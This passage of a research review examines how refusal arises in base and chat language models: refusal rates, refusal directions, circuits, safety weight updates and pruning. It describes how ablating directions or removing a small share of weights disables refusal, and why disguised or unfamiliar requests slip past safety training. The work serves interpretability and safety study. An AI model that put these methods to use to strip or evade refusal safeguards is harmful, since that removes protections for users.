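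The rate rose from 33% to 45% when assistant conversations entered the training data, as the curated-data explanation predicts. But midtraining also added large amounts of mathematics, code and question answering, any of which could have changed how the model responds. The 33% rate before midtraining also doesn't show what ordinary human writing alone would produce, because Olmo 3 dates from 2025 and its web text probably contains some chatbot replies.

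The harmfulness of the answers barely changed over the same stages. Orgad and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how willing the model was to comply and how specific its help was. The score was 0.70 after pretraining and 0.67 at the end of base training, while the refusal rate rose by 17 percentage points. Their refusal count includes warnings that a request is illegal or unethical, so much of the increase may come from harmful answers that included such warnings.

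A smaller, older Olmo model gave a different result. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 60 harmful prompts and used a separate language model to judge the replies. The base model showed little refusal behaviour, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts. OLMo 2's developers had also used the Flan data, so instructions for ordinary tasks may not be enough to teach refusal. But the two studies differ in model size, prompts and scoring, and any of these could explain the different results.

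Ettinger and colleagues trained models on an intermediate midtraining mix with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the number of tokens the same. The model trained with this data scored better on every group of benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics and code, averaging 50.7 against 48.8. Giving harmful requests to the same two models would show how much the added data contributes to refusal.

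### Why the rates vary so much

Published refusal rates for related models differ widely:

| Model family | Yu and colleagues, BeaverTails | Yu and colleagues, HarmBench | Orgad and colleagues, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.04% (3-8B) | 55.35% (3-8B) | 19% (3.1-8B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35.15% (7B) | 61.01% (7B) | 48% (14B) |
| Mistral 7B | 15.63% (v0.1) | 35.85% (v0.1) | 23% (v0.3) |

Llama refuses more often than Qwen on BeaverTails and less often on the other two benchmarks. Some of this is sampling error. Yu and colleagues say the BeaverTails test uses 50 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Chance could explain the difference between Llama's two rates in their study, but it is unlikely to explain the 26-point difference between Qwen's two rates.

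The models also received different prompts. Orgad and colleagues started each reply with the opening of a compliant answer, so to refuse, the model had to abandon an answer it had already begun. This probably lowered the measured refusal rates, while counting warnings as refusals raised them. Kissane and colleagues changed the speaker label in the Gemma base model's chat format from "model" to "assistant". This could affect the result if base models refuse partly because they are predicting what an assistant would write.

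The scoring method can also affect whether a reply counts as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched the whole reply, up to 512 tokens, for refusal phrases, while Kissane and colleagues looked only at how it began. The two rules should usually agree for a chat model, but a base model may answer the request and then continue with an invented conversation in which someone apologises. That reply would be a refusal under the first rule but not the second. To limit this problem, Yu and colleagues cut each HarmBench reply where a new conversational turn began and examined only the first 150 characters of what remained.

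At least six of Llama-3-8B's 159 replies on HarmBench were scored as both refusing and harmful. Yu and colleagues counted 55.35% of the replies as refusals, and a separate safety model rated 48.43% as harmful, which adds up to more than 100%. A reply that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions could be scored both ways.

Phrase matching also cannot distinguish "I cannot help with that because it is dangerous" from "I cannot understand the question". This matters little for a chat model, but many of the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia were of the second kind. Damage to the model can also change the measured refusal rate. When Yu and colleagues switched off a small random set of MLP neurons as a control, the refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 61.01% to 22.64% in Qwen but rose from 35.85% to 42.14% in Mistral.

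The exact percentages are therefore not very informative, and comparisons between studies are even less so. The finding that base models refuse some harmful requests is much better supported, since it holds across several model families, benchmarks and scoring rules. The main exception is the small OLMo 2 model.

### What "base model" can mean

The developers of Qwen2 and Olmo 3 trained them only to predict the next token, but included examples of an assistant at work in the training data. The models are therefore base models if the term refers only to the training objective, but not if it excludes models trained on such examples. One commenter on the post made this distinction, agreeing that such models learn by next-token prediction but disputing that they learn only from "the internet".

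Comparing a base model with its chat model could miss part of what assistant training teaches if the base model has already learned from assistant conversations, as may be true of Qwen and Olmo 3. LLaMA 1 and Pythia avoid this problem because their refusals before fine-tuning come from text written before ChatGPT, but they are weak models and their refusals are often confused. Olmo offers a choice of baseline. Orgad and colleagues use "base" for the checkpoint at the end of the main pretraining run, which refused 33% of harmful requests, while the Allen Institute uses it for the model two stages later, which refused 50%.

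## Whether base and chat models use the same internal signal to refuse

A base model and its chat model may both refuse a request without using the same internal signal. Researchers test for a shared signal by finding a refusal direction in one model and using it in the other. *Backward transfer* means using the chat model's direction in the base model, and *forward transfer* means the reverse. Backward transfer usually works and forward transfer usually fails, so the two tests, taken separately, suggest different answers about whether the models share a signal.

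### Steering base models with either direction

Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one difference-in-means direction in each base model and another in its chat version. Adding either direction to the base model made it refuse over 88% of 100 harmful requests, but also many harmless ones. The wording of the refusals depended slightly on which model the direction came from.

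Ablating a direction is a stricter test than adding it, because adding a direction can make a model more likely to refuse even if the model never normally uses it. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating either direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these base models already used.

LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Adding either the base or the chat direction raised its refusal rate, although the base direction often produced "incompetent refusals", but ablating either one barely changed the rate. In Vicuna, its chat version, only ablating the chat direction suppressed refusal. LLaMA 1 therefore responds to the chat direction but doesn't depend on it to refuse. Labunets also found that ablation had a negligible effect in the OLMo 2 1B base model, though that model refused very little to begin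 with.

### Using base directions in chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model's directions for refusal and truthfulness transfer to its post-trained versions. To find each model's truthfulness direction, they subtracted the average activation for false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in China", from the average for true ones. The directions were very similar in the Llama-3.1-8B base model, a supervised fine-tuned version and the Instruct model. On statements about cities, a probe built from the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. The base direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did.

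Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction had low cosine similarity with those of the supervised fine-tuned and Instruct models. They then tested all three directions in the Instruct model, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The model normally refused 98% of the harmful requests. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1%, and ablating the supervised fine-tuned model's direction reduced it to 36%, but ablating the base model's reduced it only to 95%. The model normally refused none of the harmless requests. It refused 100% of them when they added its own direction, 98% when they added the supervised fine-tuned model's, and only 8% when they added the base model's.

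In the supervised-tuned model, adding the base direction raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but ablating it left the refusal rate on harmful requests at 99%. Ablating the model's own direction reduced that rate only to 79%, so no single direction accounted for most of its refusals.

The base direction induced refusal in the supervised-tuned model but not in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO training may have made the Instruct model less inclined to refuse. They did not test this, and their comparison cannot isolate the effect of DPO. Both models were trained from the same base, but the supervised-tuned model comes from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 project and the Instruct model from Meta, so they differ in their data and in many other ways.

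The base direction was not very effective in the base model either. Ablating it reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, although adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Its failure in the Instruct model may therefore be due as much to the poor quality of the direction as to changes from training.

Two other chat models gave these refusal rates:

| Chat model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, own direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated | Harmless, unchanged | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
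|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Du and colleagues count both Gemma and Qwen as failures of forward transfer. This is fair for Gemma, but in Qwen, ablating the base model's direction removed most refusals and worked almost as well as ablating the chat model's own direction.

Kissane and colleagues studied the same Qwen and Gemma models as Du and colleagues, so the choice of models does not explain their different conclusions. The two groups mostly ran different tests. Kissane and colleagues applied directions mainly to base models, while Du and colleagues applied directions from base models to chat models. Their results for Gemma are consistent. The direction from the chat model controls refusal in both models, while the direction from the base model controls it only in the base model.

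Factual knowledge shows the opposite transfer pattern to refusal. When Du and colleagues copied activations carrying factual knowledge from one Llama model to the other, base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They concluded that post-training kept the old representations of facts and developed new ones.

### How different the directions are

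Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the base and chat refusal directions in Olmo 3 7B. Two unrelated directions in the model's activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.012. Under a stricter baseline that accounted for how the model's activations vary, 95% of random directions scored below 0.070. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the chat direction.

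Noise could make two similar directions look different, so Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the prompts in half and compared the directions from the two halves. The reliability was 0.99 for both models. The usual correction for noise raises the measured cosine similarity only to 0.156, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The cosine similarity also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base direction was not gradually turning into the chat direction.

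For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. By the end of pretraining, these had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their final pretrained form. The paper contrasts this with the 0.155 for refusal, but the 0.999 is between stages of pretraining, while the 0.155 is between a base model and a chat model. It is fairer to compare refusal with the moral directions before and after supervised fine-tuning, which have a cosine similarity of 0.757. Refusal still changed far more, but the difference is smaller.

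In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) avoided the uncertainty about intermediate training stages by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B themselves, with three methods. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. When they recomputed the directions from resampled prompts, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions was usually above 0.9, but it fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of the trained Qwen models.

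### Why a direction may transfer only one way

Arditi and colleagues found earlier that harmful prompts shift a base model's activations along the chat model's refusal direction. The low similarities can still be consistent with this finding if the shift is only a small part of the difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a signal that later layers turn into refusal and the topic of the request. In both models, harmless requests average (0, 0). Harmful requests average (1, 6) in the base model, which is mostly topic, and (10, 0) in the chat model, which is all refusal signal. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 1/√37, or about 0.16, close to the figure for Olmo 3.

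- Adding the chat direction, (10, 0), to a harmless request in the base model produces ten times the refusal signal that the base model normally produces for a harmful one.
- Adding the base direction, (1, 6), to a harmless request in the chat model produces only a tenth of the signal that normally leads to refusal there.
- Ablating the base direction takes the base model's harmful average from (1, 6) to (0, 0), but reduces the refusal signal in the chat model only from 10 to about 9.7.

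With these numbers, the chat direction would work in both models and the base direction only in the base model, the same pattern as in Gemma. The example assumes that the base direction mixes refusal with other things and that a base model can respond to a refusal signal it rarely produces.

The evidence that the direction mixes refusal with harmfulness is indirect. Joad and colleagues computed a reference direction in a chat model from harmful requests it refused and harmless ones it answered. A direction computed in the same way from other prompts had an average cosine of 0.70 with the reference. The average was only 0.39 for a direction computed from harmless requests alone, comparing those the model refused with those it answered. The usual method therefore partly captures the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even in a chat model. The mixing should be worse in a base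 model, which answers many of the harmful requests, but this experiment did not include base models.

In Olmo 3, the base direction overlapped with moral content slightly more than 95% of comparable random directions, while the chat direction did not. This also suggests a mixture, but the evidence is weak. Reblitz-Richardson cautions that such overlaps are hard to interpret at the token where the chat model's refusal is determined.

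Both transfer studies compared harmful requests with harmless ones. A direct test would instead compute the base direction by comparing harmful requests that the base model refused with harmful requests that it answered, then try that direction in the chat model.

There is better evidence that base models respond to a signal they rarely produce. Adding the chat model's refusal direction made base models refuse, and in LLaMA 1 this worked even though ablating the direction had little effect. However, adding the direction might raise the probability of words such as "I cannot" almost directly, with very little processing by the base model's later layers. That explanation fits less well with the ablation results in Qwen and Gemma, where removing the direction stopped refusals that the base models produced on their own.

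The length of the base direction may matter too. Du and colleagues added it at its original length, while Kissane and colleagues adjusted its strength. A vector that points the right way can still be too short to cause refusal when added, but its length doesn't affect ablation. This would explain why the base direction worked well for ablation but poorly for addition in Qwen, though not why both failed in Gemma and the Llama Instruct model. Adding the base direction at several strengths would show whether length matters, but Du and colleagues do not report doing so.

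Safety training might also leave the base model's refusal signal in place and add a new one. Ablating the base direction would then fail to stop refusals, because the new signal would still produce them. But adding the base direction should still cause refusals, unless the added vector was too short, and it did so on only 8% of harmless requests in the Llama Instruct model and 9% in Gemma. No one has tested this explanation directly.

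### What the chat template contributes

Du and colleagues gave the Llama base model plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and the Instruct model its official chat template. They also chose the most effective token position for each direction, which was the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. These differences could lower the similarity between the directions even if the models work in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues showed that a chat model's activations can shift from grouping by harmfulness to grouping by refusal within a few template tokens.

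Qwen partly controls for formatting, because Du and colleagues used the same template, layer and token position for its base and chat versions. Ablating the base direction worked best in Qwen. But it failed in Gemma, where the layer and position also matched and the two templates were nearly identical, so formatting cannot explain all the failures.

In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared the activations of base and chat models on the same prompts, first with the chat template applied only to the chat model and the base model given raw text, then with the template applied to both. Applying it to both reduced the number of dimensions needed to describe 95% of the difference in activations by a factor of 2.0 in Gemma 2, 2.2 in Qwen 2.5 and 3.9 in Llama 3.1. Much of the apparent effect of training therefore came from the template.

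This problem affects a difference-in-means direction less. If the template shifts the activations for harmful and harmless prompts equally, subtracting one average from the other removes the shift. The template still affects the direction if it also changes how the model processes harm, for example by prompting it to prepare a reply.

Nakamura also measured whether training shifted activations along the chat model's refusal direction. With both models using the template, the main direction of the difference had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction. Subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts raised this to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. The reason is easier to see from the averages. With r for a model's harmful average minus its harmless average:

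(chat harmful − base harmful) − (chat harmless − base harmless) = r(chat) − r(base)

Subtracting r(base) from r(chat) gives a vector that points in nearly the same direction as r(chat) whenever r(base) is much shorter, regardless of where r(base) points. For example, if r(chat) is (10, 0) and r(base) is (1, 0), the difference is (9, 0), which has a cosine of exactly 1 with r(chat) even though the base model already used the same direction. The high cosines therefore show that training added a great deal along the chat direction, but not whether that direction was new.

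In Qwen and Llama, comparing one base direction with one chat direction may also miss other parts of the signal, whether shared or changed. Nakamura removed the three main directions of the template-matched difference from a band of middle layers in the chat models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, but only from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions had almost no effect.

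### Searching for a refusal circuit in the base model

Researchers can also look for continuity by finding the components that produce a base model's refusals and following them through training. Yu and colleagues searched for a *refusal circuit* in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, although the Mistral model appears to be the instruction-tuned version.

They treated each row of the MLPs' weight matrices as a component that they could switch on or off. With z for the output of a weight matrix and M for a mask of ones and zeros, the mask divides the output into two parts:

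z = Mz + (I − M)z

The first part belongs to the circuit and the second to the remainder. Yu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the masks. The training rewarded masks for which the circuit was small and produced refusals on its own, while the remainder on its own produced harmful answers. Since the ones and zeros in a mask cannot change gradually, they gave each row a continuous score and rounded it to one or zero whenever they ran the model.

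The resulting circuits made up less than 1% of each model. On harmful questions from BeaverTails, the isolated circuits refused 100% of the time and the remainders 0%. The intact models had refused between 16% and 48%. On HarmBench, Yu and colleagues compared removing the circuit with removing an equally large random set of rows. The share of responses rated harmful was:

| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random rows removed |
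|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the circuit clearly had a larger effect than removing random rows. In Qwen, removing random rows produced more than half of the increase, so general damage to the model may account for much of the effect.

The 1% figure also leaves out part of the "isolated" circuit, because the masks covered only the MLPs and left attention whole. Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates, so the isolated circuit may depend heavily on components outside the mask.

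### Whether the search finds a circuit or builds one

Choosing which rows to keep is a form of training, so a search that rewards refusal text could build a refusing network from rows that do something else in the intact model. The 100% refusal rate adds to this concern, because we might expect a circuit that only accounted for the base model's behaviour to refuse about as often as the base model does.

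The main evidence against this objection is that removing the circuit from the intact models almost eliminated their refusals, on prompts that Yu and colleagues had not used in the search. This shows that the chosen rows matter to the base model's normal behaviour. But the search also rewarded masks whose removal led to harmful answers, so this test is not fully independent of the search. A useful control would be to run the same search for a behaviour the base model does not show. If that also found a small circuit with a 100% success rate, the isolation result would be weak evidence about refusal.

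It is also unclear whether the isolated circuits can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Yu and colleagues showed that the circuits can produce refusals, but they tested them only on harmful requests, and their search for the circuits did not reward helpful answers to harmless ones. They measured refusals of harmless requests only in complete models after further safety training.

Independent searches on the same Llama checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average, measured as the number of rows two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits of equal size, about 41% of the rows in one also appear in the other. Random circuits this small would overlap by less than 1%, so the searches were converging on some of the same rows.

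However, more than half of each circuit was replaceable. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the model can produce refusals in several redundant ways, but the result is equally consistent with the objection that many different sets of rows can be made to produce refusal text. They also suggest that the shared rows may support basic language ability, so even these rows might not be specific to refusal. Safety training confined to the circuits generally reduced harmful answers more than training confined to random rows, which is the best evidence that the circuits are more than an artefact.

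### How the circuit changes during safety training

Yu and colleagues then gave the Llama-3-8B base model supervised safety training and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints was 98% at the start and fell to 78% after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit overlapped by about 60% with the one found after several steps of training. Yu and colleagues conclude that the refusal circuit changes gradually as training adds some components and drops others.

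The overlap across safety training was 60%, compared with 26% between independent searches on a single checkpoint. This difference may not show strong continuity, because each search in the sequence started from the previous result, which favours a high overlap. The search could also have caused some of the drift, since many different circuits work even in an unchanged model. Repeating the same chain of searches on the unchanged base model would show how much drift occurs without safety training.

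## What the safety update does to the weights

Yu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce refusals. A more direct way to find out what safety fine-tuning does is to subtract the weights before it from the weights after it. For any one weight matrix, the *weight change* is:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Most of the evidence in the founding study, by Jain and colleagues, came from a small transformer. In that model, the safety update ΔW wrote mostly into new directions and acted mainly on unsafe inputs.

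### An artificial language with unsafe instructions

Whether a request is harmful can depend on the combination of its verb and object. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. Jain and colleagues built this dependence into their data. Each input had two operators, which represented verbs such as "design", and 15 to 25 text tokens, which represented the object. Each operator replaced every token with another according to a fixed rule, and the correct answer was the text after both replacements.

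The text came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that a program applies at random to expand one symbol into a sequence. Jain and colleagues divided the symbols that appear halfway through this expansion into two groups, which gave two kinds of text. Of the ten operators used in safety training, two were always safe and two were always unsafe. The other six were safe with one kind of text and unsafe with the other, so the model had to use both the operator and the text.

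Jain and colleagues first trained a six-layer transformer with about three million parameters on the grammar and the operators. They then safety fine-tuned it to keep following safe instructions but to answer every unsafe one with a repeated "null" token, which stands in for formulaic refusals such as "I cannot help with that". They did this with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, each at two learning rates.

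### Where a matrix can write and what it responds to

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Three terms describe what it can and cannot do:

- The *column space* contains every output the matrix can produce.
- The *left null space* contains the output directions at right angles to all of those, where the matrix can never write anything.
- The *row space* contains the input directions that affect the output. The matrix ignores any part of an input at right angles to its row space.

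Suppose each request has two input coordinates, s for how much it resembles ordinary safe requests and u for how much it resembles typical unsafe ones. The old matrix copies both and leaves a third output coordinate at zero, and safety training adds a change that affects only the third:

W(before): (s, u) → (s, u, 0)

ΔW: (s, u) → (0, 0, 2u)

The third coordinate is the old matrix's left null space, so the old matrix always outputs zero there. It is also the whole column space of ΔW, so the update changes only that coordinate. The row space of ΔW is the u direction, so s does not affect what the update adds.

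| Request | Input (s, u) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1, 0) | (1, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Unsafe | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 1, 0) | (0.1, 1, 2) |
| Unsafe but looks safe | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) |

If later layers produce a refusal whenever the third coordinate exceeds 1, the model refuses only the second request. The third request is just as dangerous, but the amount ΔW adds depends on u, which is only a proxy for harm. Because u is small for the third request, ΔW adds almost as little to it as to the safe one.

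In this example, ΔW writes somewhere entirely new but relies on a signal, u, that existed before safety training. We therefore also need to know where the update's inputs came from to measure how much safety training built.

### What Jain and colleagues measured

The standard tool for finding these spaces is the *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction q, an output direction p and a strength σ, called its singular value. For an input h:

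ΔW h = σ₁ (q₁·h) p₁ + σ₂ (q₂·h) p₂ + …

The ΔW in the example has a single piece, with q = (0, 1), p = (0, 0, 1) and σ = 2.

Jain and colleagues focused on the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers. They measured how much of each output direction p lay outside the old matrix's column space, and found that most of it did. This is weak evidence by itself, because the matrix maps 192 numbers to 768. Its column space therefore covers at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a random unit vector would typically have a component of length about 0.87 outside it.

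Two other results support the finding. When a model received further ordinary instruction training, with no null tokens, its ΔW stayed much closer to the old column space. The pattern also held for the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192 and so has little or no unreachable output space. Its "null space" consists mainly of directions the old matrix used only weakly, because Jain and colleagues left the directions that together made up the last 1% of the matrix's squared size out of the column space.

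On the input side, σ(q·h) for each of the leading pieces was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. A subset of neurons lined up closely with the leading input direction and accounted for much of the effect. The difference between safe and unsafe inputs grew during training, and was larger with DPO and unlearning than with supervised fine-tuning.

### Two clusters of activations

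If ΔW adds something to unsafe inputs and almost nothing to safe ones, their activations should move apart. To test this, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations for each kind of input and compared an input's distance from the two averages:

τ(h) = ‖h − μ(unsafe)‖ − ‖h − μ(safe)‖

A positive τ means h is closer to the safe average. In the safety-trained models, τ was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. In the toy example, using the first two requests as the averages, the disguised request has a τ of about 1.7, which puts it well on the safe side.

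The unsafe cluster also changed shape. Jain and colleagues computed each cluster's covariance matrix, which describes how its members spread around their average, and compared the matrix's largest singular value with the sum of all its singular values (the *nuclear norm*). In the DPO model, the largest value made up about 62% of the sum for the unsafe cluster, which means that unsafe inputs had come to differ from one another mostly along a single direction. The figure for the safe cluster was only 12%.

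This line and the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues are different measurements. A covariance matrix leaves out the cluster's average, so the 62% describes how unsafe inputs differ among themselves, while a refusal direction runs from one cluster's average to the other's. The flattening may reflect the task, since giving the same null answer to every unsafe input requires little information about how those inputs differ. In real models, Labunets links more concentrated weight updates to refusal activations with fewer effective dimensions, and finds less concentration when the refusals in the training data begin in more varied ways.

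### Scaling the update

These measurements are correlational, so Jain and colleagues also intervened on the weights. They multiplied the change by a number α:

W(α) = W(before) + α ΔW

Setting α = 0 gives the model before safety training, and α = 1 gives the safety-trained model. Values in between produced intermediate behaviour on unsafe inputs and largely preserved performance on safe ones. The clusters moved steadily apart as α increased, also in Llama-2 7B.

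The researchers also tried values up to 1.5, which push the weights further than training did. This made the supervised model harder to jailbreak with little loss on safe inputs, but it brought no such gain for the DPO and unlearning models.

The toy example suggests why raising α above 1 can help, but only up to a point. The third coordinate is now 2αu. At α = 2.6, the disguised request reaches 1.04 and the model refuses it, while the safe request is still at 0.52. At α = 5.1, the safe request also passes 1, and the model refuses everything. A supervised update that stops early may leave room for this kind of gain, but a stronger method may not.

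Jain and colleagues then measured how sensitive each model was to its input. For a given input x, they took the length of the gradient of the model's highest output score f:

sensitivity at x = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖

Low sensitivity means that slight changes to the input barely change the score. Safety training lowered sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. This fits the task, because the right answer to a safe instruction depends on every token, while the answer to an unsafe one is always the same. Low sensitivity should also make it harder to turn a refusal into an answer by slightly changing the input, and attacks were less successful against the DPO and unlearning models than against the supervised one.

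### Unsafe inputs that the update misses

A jailbreak can change a prompt substantially. Jain and colleagues built artificial versions of several kinds of jailbreak and measured how accurately the model carried out the unsafe instruction. For the DPO model with the higher learning rate, accuracy was 31.5% when one operator was safe and the other unsafe, and 97.2% when the text mixed safe and unsafe material. It was 96.1% with operators that did the same job as familiar ones but had never appeared in safety training. These unfamiliar operators correspond to a request in a language that the safety data did not cover.

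The successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs. Like the disguised request in the toy example, these activations had only a small component along the input directions that ΔW responds to, so ΔW had little effect on them. The unfamiliar operators are the clearest case. The model could carry them out, so it had learned their meaning in pretraining, but safety fine-tuning had not made ΔW respond to them.

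Jain and colleagues' explanation covers only attacks that hide a request from the update. In some of the real jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied, u would be large and the model would still not refuse, so the failure must come after recognition.

### How much carries over to Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. In both chat models, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters. In Llama-2, the output directions of ΔW lay largely outside the old column space, and unsafe prompts shifted further from the original model's activation space than safe prompts did, a difference that grew in deeper layers. The 62% figure, the sensitivity result and the test of which inputs ΔW responds to come from the synthetic model.

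Meta had not released an instruction-tuned Llama-2 without safety training, so ΔW here is the chat weights minus the pretrained weights, which combines the changes from instruction and safety training. This prevented the comparison with ordinary instruction training that made the synthetic result convincing. The baseline for a random direction is high here too. Llama-2 7B's MLPs expand 4,096 dimensions to 11,008, so a random direction would have a component of about 0.79 or more outside the column space.

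Safe and unsafe prompts were also easier to tell apart in the Llama test than in the synthetic one. Safe prompts included teaching French and composing music, while unsafe ones included hijacking airplanes and poisoning the environment. In most of these examples, the verb alone is enough to tell whether the prompt is safe, so the test does not show that Llama's clusters depend on a combination of operator and object.

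The pretrained Llama-2 did not show the clusters, although classifiers can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in base models. These results are compatible because a trained classifier can use a faint signal along one direction among thousands, while τ depends on distance across all of them, where a faint signal is easily lost. Safety training may therefore have amplified a distinction already present in the pretrained model.

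The synthetic model could hardly have shown this kind of reuse. Its earlier training did not reward it for distinguishing safe combinations from unsafe ones, and the null answer first appeared in safety fine-tuning, so the model had to learn both the distinction and the refusal from scratch. Real base models are pretrained on text that discusses harm, and many already refuse. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can work through a small, selective change to the MLPs, but it reveals little about how much of that change would be new in a model pretrained on human text.

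### Moving the trained weights into another model

A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by testing real weight changes. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into the version without safety training and counted how many refusals carried over. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. Because the first model could already follow instructions, the difference between the two is much closer to a pure safety update than the difference between Llama-2 and its chat version.

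The test used 100 harmful requests that the original model answered and the trained model refused. Copying all of the trained model's weights into the original would therefore give 100 refusals, and copying none would give 0.

| Weights copied | Refusals of 100 harmful requests | Refusals of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
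| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The MLPs carried far more of the refusal behaviour than attention did, which supports Jain and colleagues' decision to study MLPs and fits Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs write most of the refusal evidence. But MLPs have several times as many weights as attention in these models, and Zong and colleagues did not correct for this, so size may explain part of the difference.

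When copied separately, the attention and MLP changes account for only 69 of the 100 refusals between them. The other 31 appeared only when the changes were combined. Combinations also mattered within the MLPs, which were divided into seven blocks of four layers. The best single block, layers 8 to 11, produced 13 refusals. The best six blocks found by a step-by-step search produced 64, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61.

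In the other pair, whose safety-trained model is from the Llama-3.1-8B family, no single block produced more than 2 refusals on any set of 30 requests, but all the MLPs together produced 21, 4 and 17 on the three sets. Analyzing ΔW one matrix at a time, as Jain and colleagues did, cannot detect such interactions.

Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches that Zong and colleagues ran across the two pairs. These layers are in the first half of the network, whereas Jain and colleagues saw the strongest clustering near the end. A change in an early layer can grow as later layers process it, so the effect of an update may be largest well after the layers whose weights changed. This explanation has not been tested, and two pairs of similar size are too few to show that layers 8 to 11 matter in general.

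The MLP weights also brought over refusals of 33 out of 100 harmless requests. Zong and colleagues had picked requests that the trained model wrongly refused, so this figure is not an error rate for harmless requests in general. The result shows that the same set of weights carries both the wanted and the unwanted refusals.

### How few weights refusal depends on

A chat model might rely on only a small part of its weights to refuse. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-chat 7B and 13B in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Their results concern the weights that refusal needs, whether those came from pretraining or safety training, because they did not use the base model.

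They scored each weight by how much the model's loss would change, to a first approximation, if that weight became zero:

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

Wei and colleagues scored each weight twice, once using refusals of harmful requests and once using ordinary instructions. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed refusal but also ruined the model's other abilities, so they removed only weights that scored high for safety and not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of all weights this way eliminated almost all refusals.

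They also looked at *ranks*, the separate pieces that a decomposition like the one above produces. After they excluded the ranks important to ordinary answers, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusal. In one case, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 0.58.

The damage can be greater. For the 3% result, Wei and colleagues required only that accuracy stay above 0.5. Three of the six tests have two possible answers and three have four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would therefore remove nearly 40% of the model's accuracy above chance. They also counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, so incoherent text could count as a harmful answer.

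More than half of the attention heads had activations that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, yet removing the most accurate heads suppressed refusal less effectively than removing the selected weights. Information about harm is spread widely through the network, but refusal seems to depend on a much smaller part of it. The weights important to safety overlapped less with those important to ordinary answers in the MLPs than in attention.

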